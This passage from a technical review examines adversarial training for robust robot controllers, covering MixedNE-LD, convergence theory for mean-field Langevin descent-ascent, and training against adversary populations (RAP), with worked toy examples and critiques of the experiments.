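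At a low temperature, sampling is close to optimization because the distribution being sampled concentrates on near-optimal solutions. *Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) uses this to analyse the method as a way of training models.

In the game version, each new distribution depends on all the earlier ones. A faithful implementation has to store samples from every past round and evaluate gradients against all of them, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. Hsieh and colleagues therefore propose a heuristic that reduces computation with two shortcuts, neither of which the convergence theorem covers. It replaces each distribution with a running average of its samples, which is a single set of weights, and it uses only the opponent's latest average instead of the whole history.

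The heuristic still worked well on image generation. After 100,000 training steps on photographs of bedrooms, the popular optimizer Adam produced only noise, while the heuristic produced images of reasonable quality. On handwritten digits, all the methods did about equally well. Hsieh and colleagues judged the images by eye because they considered the usual numerical scores unreliable.

### MixedNE-LD, line by line

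MixedNE-LD is the same heuristic with the return J as the payoff. It starts from random weights θ₁ and ω₁. In round t it does the following:

1. Copy the current weights θ_t into a sample θ⁽¹⁾ and a running average θ̄, and do the same for the adversary.
2. Take a noisy uphill step with the controller's sample against the frozen adversary: θ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇θ J(θ⁽ᵏ⁾, ω_t) + √(2η) ε_t ξ.
3. Take a noisy downhill step with the adversary's sample against the frozen controller: ω⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = ω⁽ᵏ⁾ − η ∇ω J(θ_t, ω⁽ᵏ⁾) + √(2η) ε_t ξ′.
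4. Move each running average towards its new sample: θ̄ ← (1 − β) θ̄ + β θ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and likewise for ω̄. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the damping factor.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 a total of K_t times.
6. Move the current weights towards the running averages: θ_{t+1} = (1 − β) θ_t + β θ̄, and likewise for ω.

The program returns the last θ and the last ω, so its output is one controller and one adversary rather than a pair of distributions. The controller also faces only one adversary at a time during training, although noise perturbs that adversary's weights. The average guarantee of a mixed equilibrium therefore doesn't cover the returned controller.

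### The wind example at a positive temperature

Adding entropy to the wind example gives the distributions that a perfect sampler would produce. The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. Each player now receives a bonus of τ times its own entropy:

$$\min_p\max_q\;\mathbb{E}\left[(u+w)^2\right]-\tau H(p)+\tau H(q).$$

The solution has the exponential form again:

$$p(u)\propto e^{-u^2/\tau},\qquad q(w)\propto e^{\,w^2/\tau}\quad\text{for } -1\le w\le 1.$$

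We can check this using the fact that both densities have mean 0. The expected cost for a given wind w is therefore w² plus the variance of u, a constant that drops out when the density is rescaled. The same argument with the roles reversed gives the controller's density.

The controller's density is a bell curve around 0 with variance τ/2. The wind's density is lowest at 0 and peaks at both ends. A full wind is 2.7 times as likely as still air at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1. The wind's variance is 0.43 at τ = 1 and 0.89 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the equilibrium value of 1 as τ goes to 0.

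Economists call this kind of solution a logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) uses it to adjust the adversary's strength. The adversary starts at a high temperature, where it acts almost at random, and the temperature falls as the controller improves. This adversary draws a new action at every step from a distribution over actions in the current state, whereas the theory behind MixedNE-LD concerns distributions over whole networks.

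The example also shows a danger in the averaging heuristic. The wind's samples average 0, meaning no wind, so replacing the wind's distribution with its mean removes the threat. The controller's samples also average 0, but 0 is the exact solution for the controller.

In this game the controller would still learn u = 0 against the averaged wind, because its best response depends only on the mean. Averaging does harm if the controller has another option, such as a brace that makes the wind harmless but adds 0.5 to the loss. Against the two-wind mixture, the controller's loss is 0.5 with the brace and at least 1 without it, so it learns to brace. Against the averaged wind, which is still air, its loss is zero without the brace, so it learns not to brace, and a full wind then causes a loss of 1. With neural networks, the outcome is harder to predict, because averaging the weights of two networks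 does not generally average their actions.

### How much sampling and averaging the experiments did

Kamalaruban and colleagues set β = 0.9 in their robot experiments, which gives a new sample 90% of the weight in the running average. They used one inner step per round for about the first 69,000 rounds. With a single inner step, the algorithm simplifies to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\beta^2\left(\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t,\omega_t)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon_t\,\xi\right).$$

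Since β² is 0.81, this is an ordinary noisy gradient step shortened by 19%, with no averaging over samples. The number of inner steps later rises to a maximum of 15, but the two newest samples still make up 99% of the running average. So the averaging problem in the wind example hardly arises in these experiments.

There was also very little mixture to average. The noise level started between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², depending on the task, and decayed to about 3% of its starting value by the time the second inner step appeared. Even the largest starting level, 10⁻², corresponds to a temperature of 0.0001. At that temperature, a controller whose return is one point higher is e^10,000 times as likely, so a sampler would almost always stay at the best peak it could reach. In the wind example, a sampler at this temperature that started at +1 would practically never cross still air to reach −1. MixedNE-LD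 with these settings is best understood as gradient training with a little noise in the weights that fades during training.

### A theorem about escaping bad stationary points

Kamalaruban and colleagues motivate the noise with toy games in which each player picks one number between −2 and 2. The main one has the return

$$J(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega .$$

The pair θ = ω = 0 is an equilibrium with a return of 0. There are also mixed equilibria, although the paper states that θ = ω = 0 is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. For example, suppose the controller plays θ = +1 or θ = −1 with equal probability and the adversary plays ω = 0. The controller's expected return against any ω is ω², so the adversary does best at ω = 0. Against ω = 0, the controller gets 0 whatever it plays, so neither player can gain by changing.

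The difficulty for gradient methods comes from the curve θω = 1/2. The two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\omega(2\theta\omega-1),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\omega}=\theta(2\theta\omega-1),$$

and both vanish on the curve, where the return is −1/4. The adversary is doing as well as it can there. The controller is doing as badly as it can, because for a fixed ω the return is a parabola in θ that opens upwards, and the curve runs along its lowest point. A small move in either direction would help the controller, but a slope of zero gives no direction to move in.

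The theorem states that gradient play in continuous time, if it starts where θω is greater than 1/2, converges to a point on this curve. This is correct, ignoring the limits on θ and ω. The proof uses the identity

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2+\omega^2\right)=2\theta\omega(2\theta\omega-1)-2\theta\omega(2\theta\omega-1)=0,$$

which means that the distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) never changes. Play moves around a circle. If the circle's radius is at least 1, it meets the curve and play stops there. If the radius is less than 1, it never meets the curve and play orbits forever. So the paper's summary, that gradient play either gets trapped or converges to the equilibrium, is wrong in continuous time: unless play starts at the equilibrium, it never arrives. Methods with finite steps can behave differently. In the paper's plots, the extragradient method, which looks one step ahead before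 it moves, does better than plain gradient steps when both start close to the equilibrium.

The second part of the theorem concerns noise. Starting from a point on the curve, two noisy steps change the expected product to

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_3\omega_3]=\theta_1\omega_1-4\eta^2\left(\eta(\theta_1^2+\omega_1^2)+14\eta^2\right),$$

which is smaller than the starting value. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe this as a decrease in the distance to the equilibrium, but the product θω is not a distance. It is 0 at the far-off point (2, 0), and it is negative at (−1, 1).

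With a step size of 0.1 and a start at θ = ω = 0.71, the formula shows the expected product falling from 0.50 to 0.49 over two steps. Over the same two steps, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 1 to at least 1.8, again ignoring the limits. The noise adds 0.4 per step on average, and the gradient can't offset this because it always points at right angles to the line from the equilibrium. The drop in the product is also tiny compared with the product's standard deviation, which is already 0.49 after one noisy step.

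The plots do show MixedNE-LD leaving the curve, but with settings that differ from the theorem's. The theorem assumes a noise level of 1 and a single gradient step per round without damping, while the plots use a noise level of 0.01, 50 inner steps and damping β = 0.5. The long inner loop may explain the escape. With the adversary fixed near ω = 0.71, each inner step multiplies the controller's distance from the bottom of the parabola by about 1.1, so 50 steps multiply it by about 117. A tiny random perturbation is then enough to move the controller away from the bottom. Running the inner loop this long is closer to computing a best response than to sampling from a mixed equilibrium.

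A further theorem shows that Newton's method, which uses exact information about curvature, keeps θω constant in the toy game, so it can't reach the equilibrium from any start where that product isn't 0. Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest that in large networks the chance of a good start would shrink exponentially with the number of badly shaped directions. This assumes the directions don't interact, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

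From these examples, the paper claims only "a stabler training algorithm, rather than a better solution concept". According to the NeurIPS meta-review of Kamalaruban and colleagues' paper, the reviewers disagreed over whether the effect in the toy games also explains the improvement in the robots. The differences in noise and inner steps are good reason to doubt that it does.

### Experiments on simulated robots

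The robot experiments use the noisy-action game, with the adversary's strength α set to 0.1. Training uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a separate critic network learns to predict the return and supplies the gradients for both players. The eight tasks are Walker2d, Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant, Humanoid, a swimmer, a reaching arm and an inverted pendulum. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained on each for 500,000 time steps with five random seeds. They compared MixedNE-LD with the alternating gradient method of Tessler and colleagues and with Extra-Adam, an extragradient version of Adam.

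The experimenters then removed the adversary and changed the robots' mass to between half and twice the training value, and ran a similar test with friction. MixedNE-LD was more robust overall in both tests, including on the inverted pendulum, where the method of Tessler and colleagues had failed. It wasn't better in every experiment, and one of the four reviewers of Kamalaruban and colleagues' paper asked why it seemed to do worse in some.

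All the methods performed poorly in absolute terms. When Kamalaruban and colleagues varied Hopper's mass, its average returns stayed below about 900, while a Hopper that merely stands upright for a full 1,000-step episode earns about 1,000. Results from controllers that have barely learned to move are weak evidence of whether a method makes good controllers robust.

The experimenters also ran TD3, an improved version of DDPG with two critics. It raised Hopper's returns to up to about 3,500 and Ant's from a few hundred to several thousand. According to the meta-review, MixedNE-LD's advantage was much smaller with TD3. This suggests that part of the original gain came from compensating for weaknesses in DDPG.

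The comparison also favoured MixedNE-LD because it had more noise settings to choose from and could update its critic more often. The experimenters tuned the noise separately for each task and method. They tried 24 combinations for MixedNE-LD (four starting levels of weight noise with six levels of action noise), but only the six levels of action noise for each baseline. With five seeds per setting, the best of 24 will tend to look better than the best of six even if the methods are equally good. MixedNE-LD also updates the critic at every inner step, so late in training it could make up to 15 critic updates for each one in a baseline.

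The best starting noise level found in the search was 10⁻² for Walker2d and Half-Cheetah but only 10⁻⁵ for the swimmer. With so little noise, the swimmer's training was nearly the same as plain gradient training, apart from its shorter steps and extra inner steps.

### Removing the adversary

In their most informative experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary by setting α to 0 and used one inner step throughout. This turns MixedNE-LD into ordinary DDPG with noise in the controller's weight updates, and it then needs no more computation than the baselines. The resulting controllers were about as robust as those from gradient training on the full adversarial game, and sometimes more so. They recommend this one-player version for practical use because it needs much less computation than the two-player version.

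This result favors simple methods but weakens the case for mixed equilibria. If weight noise produces most of the robustness without an opponent, the gains in the two-player experiments may also come mainly from the noise. To separate the effect of the noise from that of the opponent, the meta-reviewer asked for a comparison with methods that explore by perturbing a policy's weights. The published paper has no such baseline, but it does compare the TD3 version of MixedNE-LD with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that rewards the controller for keeping its actions random. MixedNE-LD did better on every task except Walker2d.

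Weight noise might help even without an adversary. In the one-player version, the target density is proportional to exp(J(θ)/τ), so a broad peak in the return can hold more probability than a slightly higher but narrow one. A controller on a broad peak loses little when its weights change, and perhaps also when the robot's mass changes. Kamalaruban and colleagues cite earlier research on such broad regions in neural network training.

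The temperatures in the experiments seem too low for this explanation to work through the target density alone. A Hopper controller of the size used there has about 5,100 weights. If one peak is twice as wide as another in every weight, it has 2^5,100 times the volume. At a temperature of 0.0001, this advantage offsets a difference in return of only about 0.36 points. The noise more likely helps early in training, by letting the controller try different behaviours before it settles on one.

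### A later test against fresh adversaries

Changing a robot's mass doesn't reveal how badly a determined adversary could hurt it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, ran a test closer to the worst case. They froze each finished controller, trained a new adversary against it and measured the return. Their comparison includes a version of MixedNE-LD built on SAC and the single-adversary method RARL, with adversaries that apply forces to parts of the body. They also measured stability during training, as the average percentage drop in performance between one check and the next. The figures below are averages over five seeds:

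| Task | Return, RARL | Return, MixedNE-LD | Drop, RARL | Drop, MixedNE-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 107.4 | 0.0 | 56.4% | 88.3% |
| Walker run | 257.7 | 233.3 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Hopper hop | 14.3 | 15.2 | 30.2% | 36.2% |
| Cheetah run | 268.1 | 227.4 | 6.9% | 6.3% |

MixedNE-LD had the lower return on three of the four tasks and was practically level on the fourth. Its training was steadier on two tasks and less steady on the other two, so the promised gain in stability was not consistent. The differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Wu and colleagues label the ±182.7 for RARL on Cartpole a standard error, but it is probably a standard deviation, because five returns that average 107.4 and can't be negative can't have a standard error that large.

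The test has its own limits, since Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a result with body forces and SAC doesn't directly contradict one with noisy actions and DDPG. Still, their method had the highest return on all four tasks, including 96.6 on Hopper, while training against one adversary at a time. It combines the predictions of several critics and adds a bonus for disagreement that fades during training. In these experiments, better estimates of the return therefore helped more than Langevin noise.

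Some later work uses Langevin noise without relying on the idea of a mixture. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones to avoid conflicts with other aircraft and adds the noise to the updates of both the controller and the adversary. The noise's stated purpose is to keep training from getting trapped at a local saddle point, and the paper suggests scaling it with curvature estimates to speed up convergence.

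## Whether noisy gradient play converges to the mixed equilibrium

MixedNE-LD keeps a single noisy copy of each network, although the theory behind it concerns distributions of networks. An approach closer to the theory represents each distribution by a cloud of many copies and lets both clouds follow noisy gradients at the same time. Mathematicians showed in 2026 that these clouds converge to the mixed equilibrium if they start close enough to it, but that in some games clouds that start elsewhere circle forever.

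### A cloud of networks for each player

Suppose the controller's side has N networks with weights X¹, …, Xᴺ and the adversary's side has N networks with weights Y¹, …, Yᴺ. Write c(x, y) for the expected cost when a controller with weights x meets an adversary with weights y, so that c = −J. Each controller moves downhill on its average cost against all the adversaries, and each adversary moves uphill on its average against all the controllers:

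$$dX^i=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\nabla_x c(X^i,Y^j)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dB^i,\qquad dY^j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_y c(X^i,Y^j)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,d\tilde B^j .$$

The terms dB are the continuous-time version of Gaussian noise, independent for every network, and τ is the temperature. As N grows, the clouds behave more and more like two smooth densities p and q, which change according to

$$\partial_t p=\nabla\!\cdot\!\Big(p\,\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[c(x,y)]\Big)+\tau\Delta p,\qquad \partial_t q=-\nabla\!\cdot\!\Big(q\,\nabla_y\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[c(x,y)]\Big)+\tau\Delta q .$$

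In each equation the first term carries probability along the gradient, and the second spreads it out as heat spreads through metal. This pair of equations is the *mean-field Langevin descent-ascent* flow. The name "mean-field" refers to the fact that each network responds only to the average effect of the opposing cloud. The flow descends in p and ascends in q on the entropy-regularized cost

$$F_\tau(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;y\sim q}[c(x,y)]-\tau H(p)+\tau H(q),$$

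which is the objective from the wind example at a positive temperature. Its equilibrium satisfies

$$p^*(x)\propto e^{-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q^*}[c(x,y)]/\tau},\qquad q^*(y)\propto e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[c(x,y)]/\tau},$$

and for each positive τ there is exactly one such pair.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that if the flow converges, it converges to this pair. This is because once both densities stop changing, the average cost for every network is fixed, and the only density that Langevin dynamics leaves unchanged under a fixed cost is the exponential one. Each density is then a regularized best response to the other.

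Their theorem leaves open whether the densities ever stop changing, and Wang and Chizat (2024) pose this question in *Open problem*. There was reason to expect convergence, because a single player facing a frozen opponent converges exponentially fast, and the regularized cost is strictly convex in p and strictly concave in q. But this convexity and concavity hold for mixing, in which a player moves probability directly from one place to another, as entropic mirror descent does. Gradient steps can only move each network to a neighbouring point, and along such moves the cost can fail to be convex for p or concave for q.

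### Convergence from nearby starts

Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent—ascent and associated particle system*, proved that the equilibrium attracts nearby starts. They assume that c has continuous second derivatives and that every weight lives on a circle, so that it wraps around like an angle. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance W₂, the root-mean-square distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other. If the two clouds start within some distance δ of the equilibrium, then

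$$W_2(p_t,p^*)+W_2(q_t,q^*)\;\le\;C\,e^{-\lambda t}\big(W_2(p_0,p^*)+W_2(q_0,q^*)\big).$$

The constants δ, C and λ depend on the game, and the theorem gives no practical way to check whether a starting point is close enough.

The proof examines how the regularized cost curves when the equilibrium cloud shifts slightly. Set τ = 1, let V(x) be the average cost of a controller with weights x against q*, and move each controller a small distance in the direction ∇φ(x). The second derivative of the regularized cost along this move is

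$$\int\big(\Delta\varphi-\nabla\varphi\cdot\nabla V\big)^2\,p^*(x)\,dx .$$

A square can't be negative, so the regularized cost never curves downward here, even where c does. Seo and colleagues show that the curvature has a positive minimum and stays positive for clouds near the equilibrium. The same argument applies to the adversary with the sign reversed, so near the equilibrium the game behaves like one where gradient play is known to work. They also point out that entropy alone doesn't produce this curvature, because the formula depends on p* having the exponential form that holds at an equilibrium.

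The guaranteed speed depends heavily on the temperature. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest cost in the game, the theorem covers any rate λ below

$$4\pi^2\,\tau\,e^{-R/\tau}.$$

For R = 1, the formula gives 14.5 at τ = 1, about 0.0002 at τ = 0.1, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ at τ = 0.01. These values are only lower bounds, so a particular game may converge much faster.

Still, the wind example shows that the slowdown can be real. Suppose 70% of the wind cloud sits at +1 and 30% at −1, so that the controllers gather around u = −0.4. The cost is then lowest at w = 0.4, and the gradient pushes every wind away from that point towards the nearer end. The 70/30 split can therefore change only when noise carries a wind across the low point. The cost drops by 0.36 between +1 and the low point, and by 1.96 between −1 and the low point. Winds therefore leave +1 more readily, and the split drifts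 towards 50/50, as it should. But the waiting time for a crossing grows roughly like exp(drop/τ). Near an even split the drop is 1 from either end, which gives a factor of about 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

Wang and Chizat independently proved a closely related result in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026). Their convergence rate is at least 2τ times the smaller of the two equilibrium densities' Poincaré constants. A Poincaré constant measures how quickly Langevin dynamics explores a distribution, and it is small when the distribution has well-separated peaks. They measure closeness by the χ² divergence, which compares densities point by point and is infinite between a finite set of points and a smooth density, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to a finite population. The theorem does also cover weights that range over all real numbers, under certain regularity conditions.

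Seo and colleagues also cover the case of finitely many networks, which is all a real computer can store. If each player has N networks that start near the equilibrium, the expected distance to it again shrinks exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on N, until it reaches an error floor proportional to N^(−η). The bound holds for times up to e^(θN) for some positive θ. This argument can't extend the bound to all times, because noise will eventually carry a finite set of networks out of any neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

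The floor is a serious limitation for large networks. The exponent η is 1/4 for networks with up to three weights and 1/n for those with n > 4 weights, and no finite set of points can achieve a larger exponent than 1/n. A Hopper controller with 5,100 weights would need 2^5,100 times as many copies to halve the floor. However, closeness in W₂ is a much stronger condition than a designer needs. The average cost of N independently drawn adversaries against a given controller has an error of order 1/√N, however many weights the networks have.

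### A game in which play circles forever

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, showed that the flow need not converge from every start. In their game each player picks one number, and the cost is

$$c(x,y)=\alpha xy+h(x)-h(y),\qquad\text{where}\quad h(z)=\frac{z^4}{12}-\frac{z^2}{2}.$$

Here α is the strength of the coupling between the players, not the adversary's strength in the noisy-action game. The controller's own term, h(x), is a double well with low points at x = ±√3 (about ±1.73) and a hump between them that is 0.75 higher. The adversary tries to raise the cost, and its own term has two peaks at y = ±√3 with a dip of 0.75 between them. The coupling favors the controller when x and y have opposite signs and the adversary when they have the same sign.

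Without entropy, each player chooses +√3 or −√3 with equal probability in the mixed equilibrium. Both averages are then 0, so the coupling has no effect on average, and each player is at its own best points. There is no other equilibrium. If the controller's average were positive, the adversary's best response would be a single positive number, and the controller would respond with a negative number. At a positive temperature, the equilibrium density of both players is proportional to exp((x²/2 − x⁴/12)/τ), which spreads the two points into two peaks.

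Now consider ordinary gradient play with one controller, one adversary and no noise:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\alpha y+x-\frac{x^3}{3},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\alpha x+y-\frac{y^3}{3}.$$

The coupling terms turn the point (x, y) anticlockwise around the origin. The other terms control its distance r from the origin:

$$\frac{d}{dt}r^2=2r^2-\frac23\left(x^4+y^4\right).$$

Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance r from the origin grows when r² is below 3 and shrinks when r² is above 6. Play from any start except the origin therefore ends up in the ring where r² is between 3 and 6, and Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that it approaches a single cycle there.

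When α is large, the point circles so fast that r barely changes during a lap. The average of x⁴ + y⁴ over a circle is ¾r⁴, so growth and shrinkage balance when 2r² = r⁴/2, which gives r = 2. The point's angular speed is between α − ½ and α + ½, so a lap takes about 2π/α.

It might seem that noise and an infinite cloud would break this cycle, since the cloud could spread into both wells. Suppose the controller's cloud is tightly bunched around its mean m. Each adversary feels only this mean, because the coupling is a plain product. For small noise, the variance v of the cloud follows approximately

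$$\frac12\frac{dv}{dt}\approx(1-m^2)\,v+\tau .$$

The hump drives the points apart while m is between −1 and 1, and the steep walls of the wells squeeze them together outside that range. On a circle of radius 2, m² averages 2, so the squeezing outweighs the spreading over a full lap and the variance stays close to τ. A large α also makes each pass over the hump too short for the cloud to split.

The proof is by induction on laps around the cycle. If both clouds are tight and their means are near the cycle at the start of a lap, the same is true at the end. Therefore, for a large enough α and a small enough τ, clouds that start at a point on the cycle follow it forever.

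The flow has infinitely many adversaries, but they move together and act almost like one, whereas the equilibrium needs half of them in each well. In robust control, a large adversary population can therefore fail in the same way as a single adversary, and the opponent can exploit it at every moment. With α = 1.5 and play at x = 2 and y = 0, near the cycle, the adversary could raise the cost by about 7.4 by jumping to y = 2.55.

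Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien also simulated 500 points per player with α = 1.5, long enough for roughly five laps. At τ = 0.25 the clouds kept circling, while at τ = 0.5 they appeared to settle into the equilibrium. More noise helps convergence here but makes the equilibrium less precise. At τ = 0.5 the density in each well is only 4.5 times the density on the hump, compared with 20 times at τ = 0.25.

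Their players choose from the whole number line, whereas Wang and Chizat had asked about weights that wrap around. Seo and colleagues showed that play also circles in a periodic version of the game, so the answer to the original question is no in general. However, in every such game the flow does converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to let the players learn at different speeds. Ma and Ying (2022) studied the extreme case, in which one player jumps to its regularized best response at every moment. The other player then faces an ordinary minimization problem, and they proved that the learning dynamics converge from any start. Lu (2023) extended the result to finite speeds that are far enough apart. This method resembles the direct approach to the wind example, which finds the worst-case wind before each small change to u. It takes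 longer because the slow player has to wait for the fast one. Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, consider this a significant limit on the method's practical use.

Another repair is to treat each player's past positions as a mixed strategy. In the double-well game, these mixtures are much closer to an equilibrium than the players' positions at any one moment. A full lap around a circle of radius 2 gives each player a mixture with an average position of 0, and this pair of mixtures has an exploitability of 0.5. The single pair x = 2 and y = 0 has an exploitability of about 7.5 at α = 1.5.

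Lu and Monmarché build this into the gradients. Each player responds to a running average of the opponent's past distributions, in which older ones count for exponentially less:

$$\frac{d\hat q}{dt}=b\,(q-\hat q).$$

The controllers follow gradients against q̂ instead of q, and the adversaries follow them against p̂ instead of p. If b is small enough, both the current distributions and their averages converge exponentially to the regularized equilibrium from any initial distributions with finite entropy. Neither player has to move more slowly than the other.

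However, the theorem can require an extremely small b. In a game where the cost and its mixed second derivatives never exceed 1 in size, it allows b up to about 0.5 at τ = 1, so the average reaches back about two units of time. At τ = 0.1, it requires b below 10⁻¹², so the average has to reach back more than a trillion units. The proof shows only that these conditions are sufficient, and much shorter memories may work in practice.

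Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024) had earlier averaged the gradients over the whole history in *Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*. They guarantee slower convergence, with an error that shrinks as a power of time instead of exponentially, but they also analyse finite steps and finitely many particles. They propose a second method, which approaches best responses in an inner loop and whose latest distributions converge without averaging. They apply their methods to zero-sum Markov games, a class of multi-step games that includes training against an adversary.

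Cai, Mitra and colleagues (2024) also restrict the game in *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*, assuming that the cost curves upward in x and downward in y everywhere by at least some fixed amount a. The unmodified flow then converges from any start, and its regularized exploitability shrinks like e^(−2at), a rate that doesn't deteriorate at low temperatures. They also give explicit bounds for an algorithm that could run on a computer. For networks with 5,100 weights, their bound requires at least 1.4 million copies per player to bring the relative entropy from the equilibrium down to 1, even with the most favourable curvature.

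But the assumption removes most of the reason for using mixtures, because a game with this curvature already has a pure equilibrium that simpler methods can find. The wind example doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its cost curves upward in the wind as well.

A final option is to replace the gradient steps with the *best-response flow*, in which each player continuously shifts probability from its current distribution to its regularized best response. *Non-convex entropic mean-field optimization via Best Response flow* (Lascu and Majka, 2025) reports that this flow was already known to converge exponentially when the payoff is convex in one distribution and concave in the other, at a rate that doesn't depend on the temperature. An expected cost always meets this condition because it is linear in each distribution. The obstacle in the double-well game is therefore the local movement of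 gradient steps. But the best-response flow leaves out the hardest part of the computation, which is finding the regularized best response. For a neural network, that is itself a long sampling problem.

Lascu and Majka's own theorem replaces the convexity condition with a requirement of strong regularization. This is useful when the points in a cloud are the neurons of one wide network, because the payoff is then not linear in the distribution. They apply the theorem to zero-sum Markov games but leave the analysis of practical algorithms to future work.

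### What carries over to training controllers

None of these theorems covers deep-learning versions such as MixedNE-LD, which runs a single chain per player and reduces the noise over time. The main convergence results are for many particles per player at a fixed temperature, and they assume smooth costs and exact gradients. Neither assumption holds for a walking robot, because hard contacts make the costs non-smooth and the gradients have to be estimated.

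Against a fixed opponent, one chain observed for a long time can replace a cloud, because it eventually visits every region in the right proportion. This reasoning fails in a game, where the opponent reacts to the chain's current position rather than its whole history. In the double-well game, a single chain whose noise fades would end up following the noiseless equations, which lead to the cycle from every start except the origin.

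Lu and Monmarché prove that the exploitability of the original game, without entropy, falls to zero if the noise shrinks very slowly. For a game with costs between −1 and 1, the noise temperature can fall no faster than about 12 divided by the logarithm of time. At that rate, it reaches 1 after about 160,000 units of time and 0.1 after about 10⁵². The theorem still assumes infinite clouds and time-averaged gradients.

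Training large populations of networks would take a lot of computation. With 500 networks per player there are 250,000 pairings, and every gradient step would need simulated episodes from all of them or from a random sample. Practical populations are therefore far smaller than the theory assumes, and more likely to miss important disturbances.

In the double-well game, 500 adversaries that start close together can stay close together, so size is a poor way to judge a population. Starting them far apart may help, because a population split about equally between the two wells is already closer to the equilibrium. The averaging theorems give some support to training against stored past opponents. The two-speed theorems favour a faster adversary, but Tessler and colleagues saw performance fall when they gave the adversary more updates than the controller. The theorems, however, assume that the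 fast player comes close to its regularized best response, which a few extra gradient steps on a neural network may not achieve.

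## Training against a uniformly sampled population

Training 500 networks per player is impractical for robots, but a handful of adversaries is feasible. Vinitsky and colleagues trained controllers against three or five at a time. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), otherwise changes little about single-adversary training, so its results test fairly directly whether extra adversaries help.

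### How RAP works

RAP plays the noisy-action game with n adversaries, each with its own network:

1. Give the controller and all n adversaries random starting weights.
2. Before each episode, pick one adversary, with equal probability for each. It plays the whole episode.
3. Run the episode until the robot falls or 1,000 steps have passed.
4. When the episodes add up to about 100,000 steps, update all the networks. The controller learns from every episode, but each adversary learns only from the episodes it played in.
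5. Return to step 2, for 700 rounds in all.

The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much a policy can change in one round. All the networks update together, whereas RARL updates its networks in turn. Vinitsky and colleagues say the extra adversaries add no running time because the computer can process them in one batch. But the adversaries share the data, so with five of them, each learns from about a fifth of the steps. The controller sees the robot's state and its own previous action but has no other memory, so it can't learn during an episode which adversary it is facing.

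RAP does not reward the adversaries for being different from one another. Any differences come from their random starting weights and from noise in the gradients, since each adversary learns from different episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues expected this to be enough, arguing that if the controller overfits to one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness. In a task with only one way to fail, they expected the adversaries to end up identical.

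### Perfect adversaries would do no more than one

Write ω₁, …, ωₙ for the weights of the n adversaries. RAP's objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\omega_i).$$

Each term in the sum contains only one adversary, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the separate minimums. These are n copies of the same problem, and their average is just the single-adversary minimum:

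$$\max_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\omega_i}J(\theta,\omega_i)=\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\omega}J(\theta,\omega).$$

If every adversary always found the worst disturbance for the current controller, training against a population would have the same effect as training against a single adversary. Any benefit must come from adversaries that fall short of the worst case, for example because gradient steps leave them at different local optima.

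Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove the same equality for a controller that trains against the worst of n adversaries instead of their average. They too conclude that the benefit comes from the optimization process. They also suggest that RAP works partly because averaging over adversaries makes the controller less pessimistic. This explanation also holds only if the adversaries are imperfect, because averaging n copies of the worst case is exactly as pessimistic as using one.

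The equality depends on the order of max and min. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Vinitsky and colleagues wrote the objective in the opposite order, with the adversaries committing first. In the wind example, the controller would then cancel the average of the n winds, leaving a cost equal to their variance. This variance is 0 for a single wind, but can reach 1 for two winds at opposite ends of the range and 8/9 for three. In this order, a population is a mixed strategy with n equally likely members, and the entire increase in worst-case cost comes from adding the second adversary. Both versions of the paper use the same algorithm, which doesn't strictly follow either order because it updates all the networks at once.

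### The wind example with several adversaries

Suppose n winds start at small random values, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the controller stays at u = 0 while they learn. The slope of the cost in w is then 2w, so a wind that starts above 0 climbs to +1 and one that starts below 0 goes to −1. The probability that all n land on the same side is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2^{\,1-n},$$

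which is 1/4 for three adversaries and 1/16 for five.

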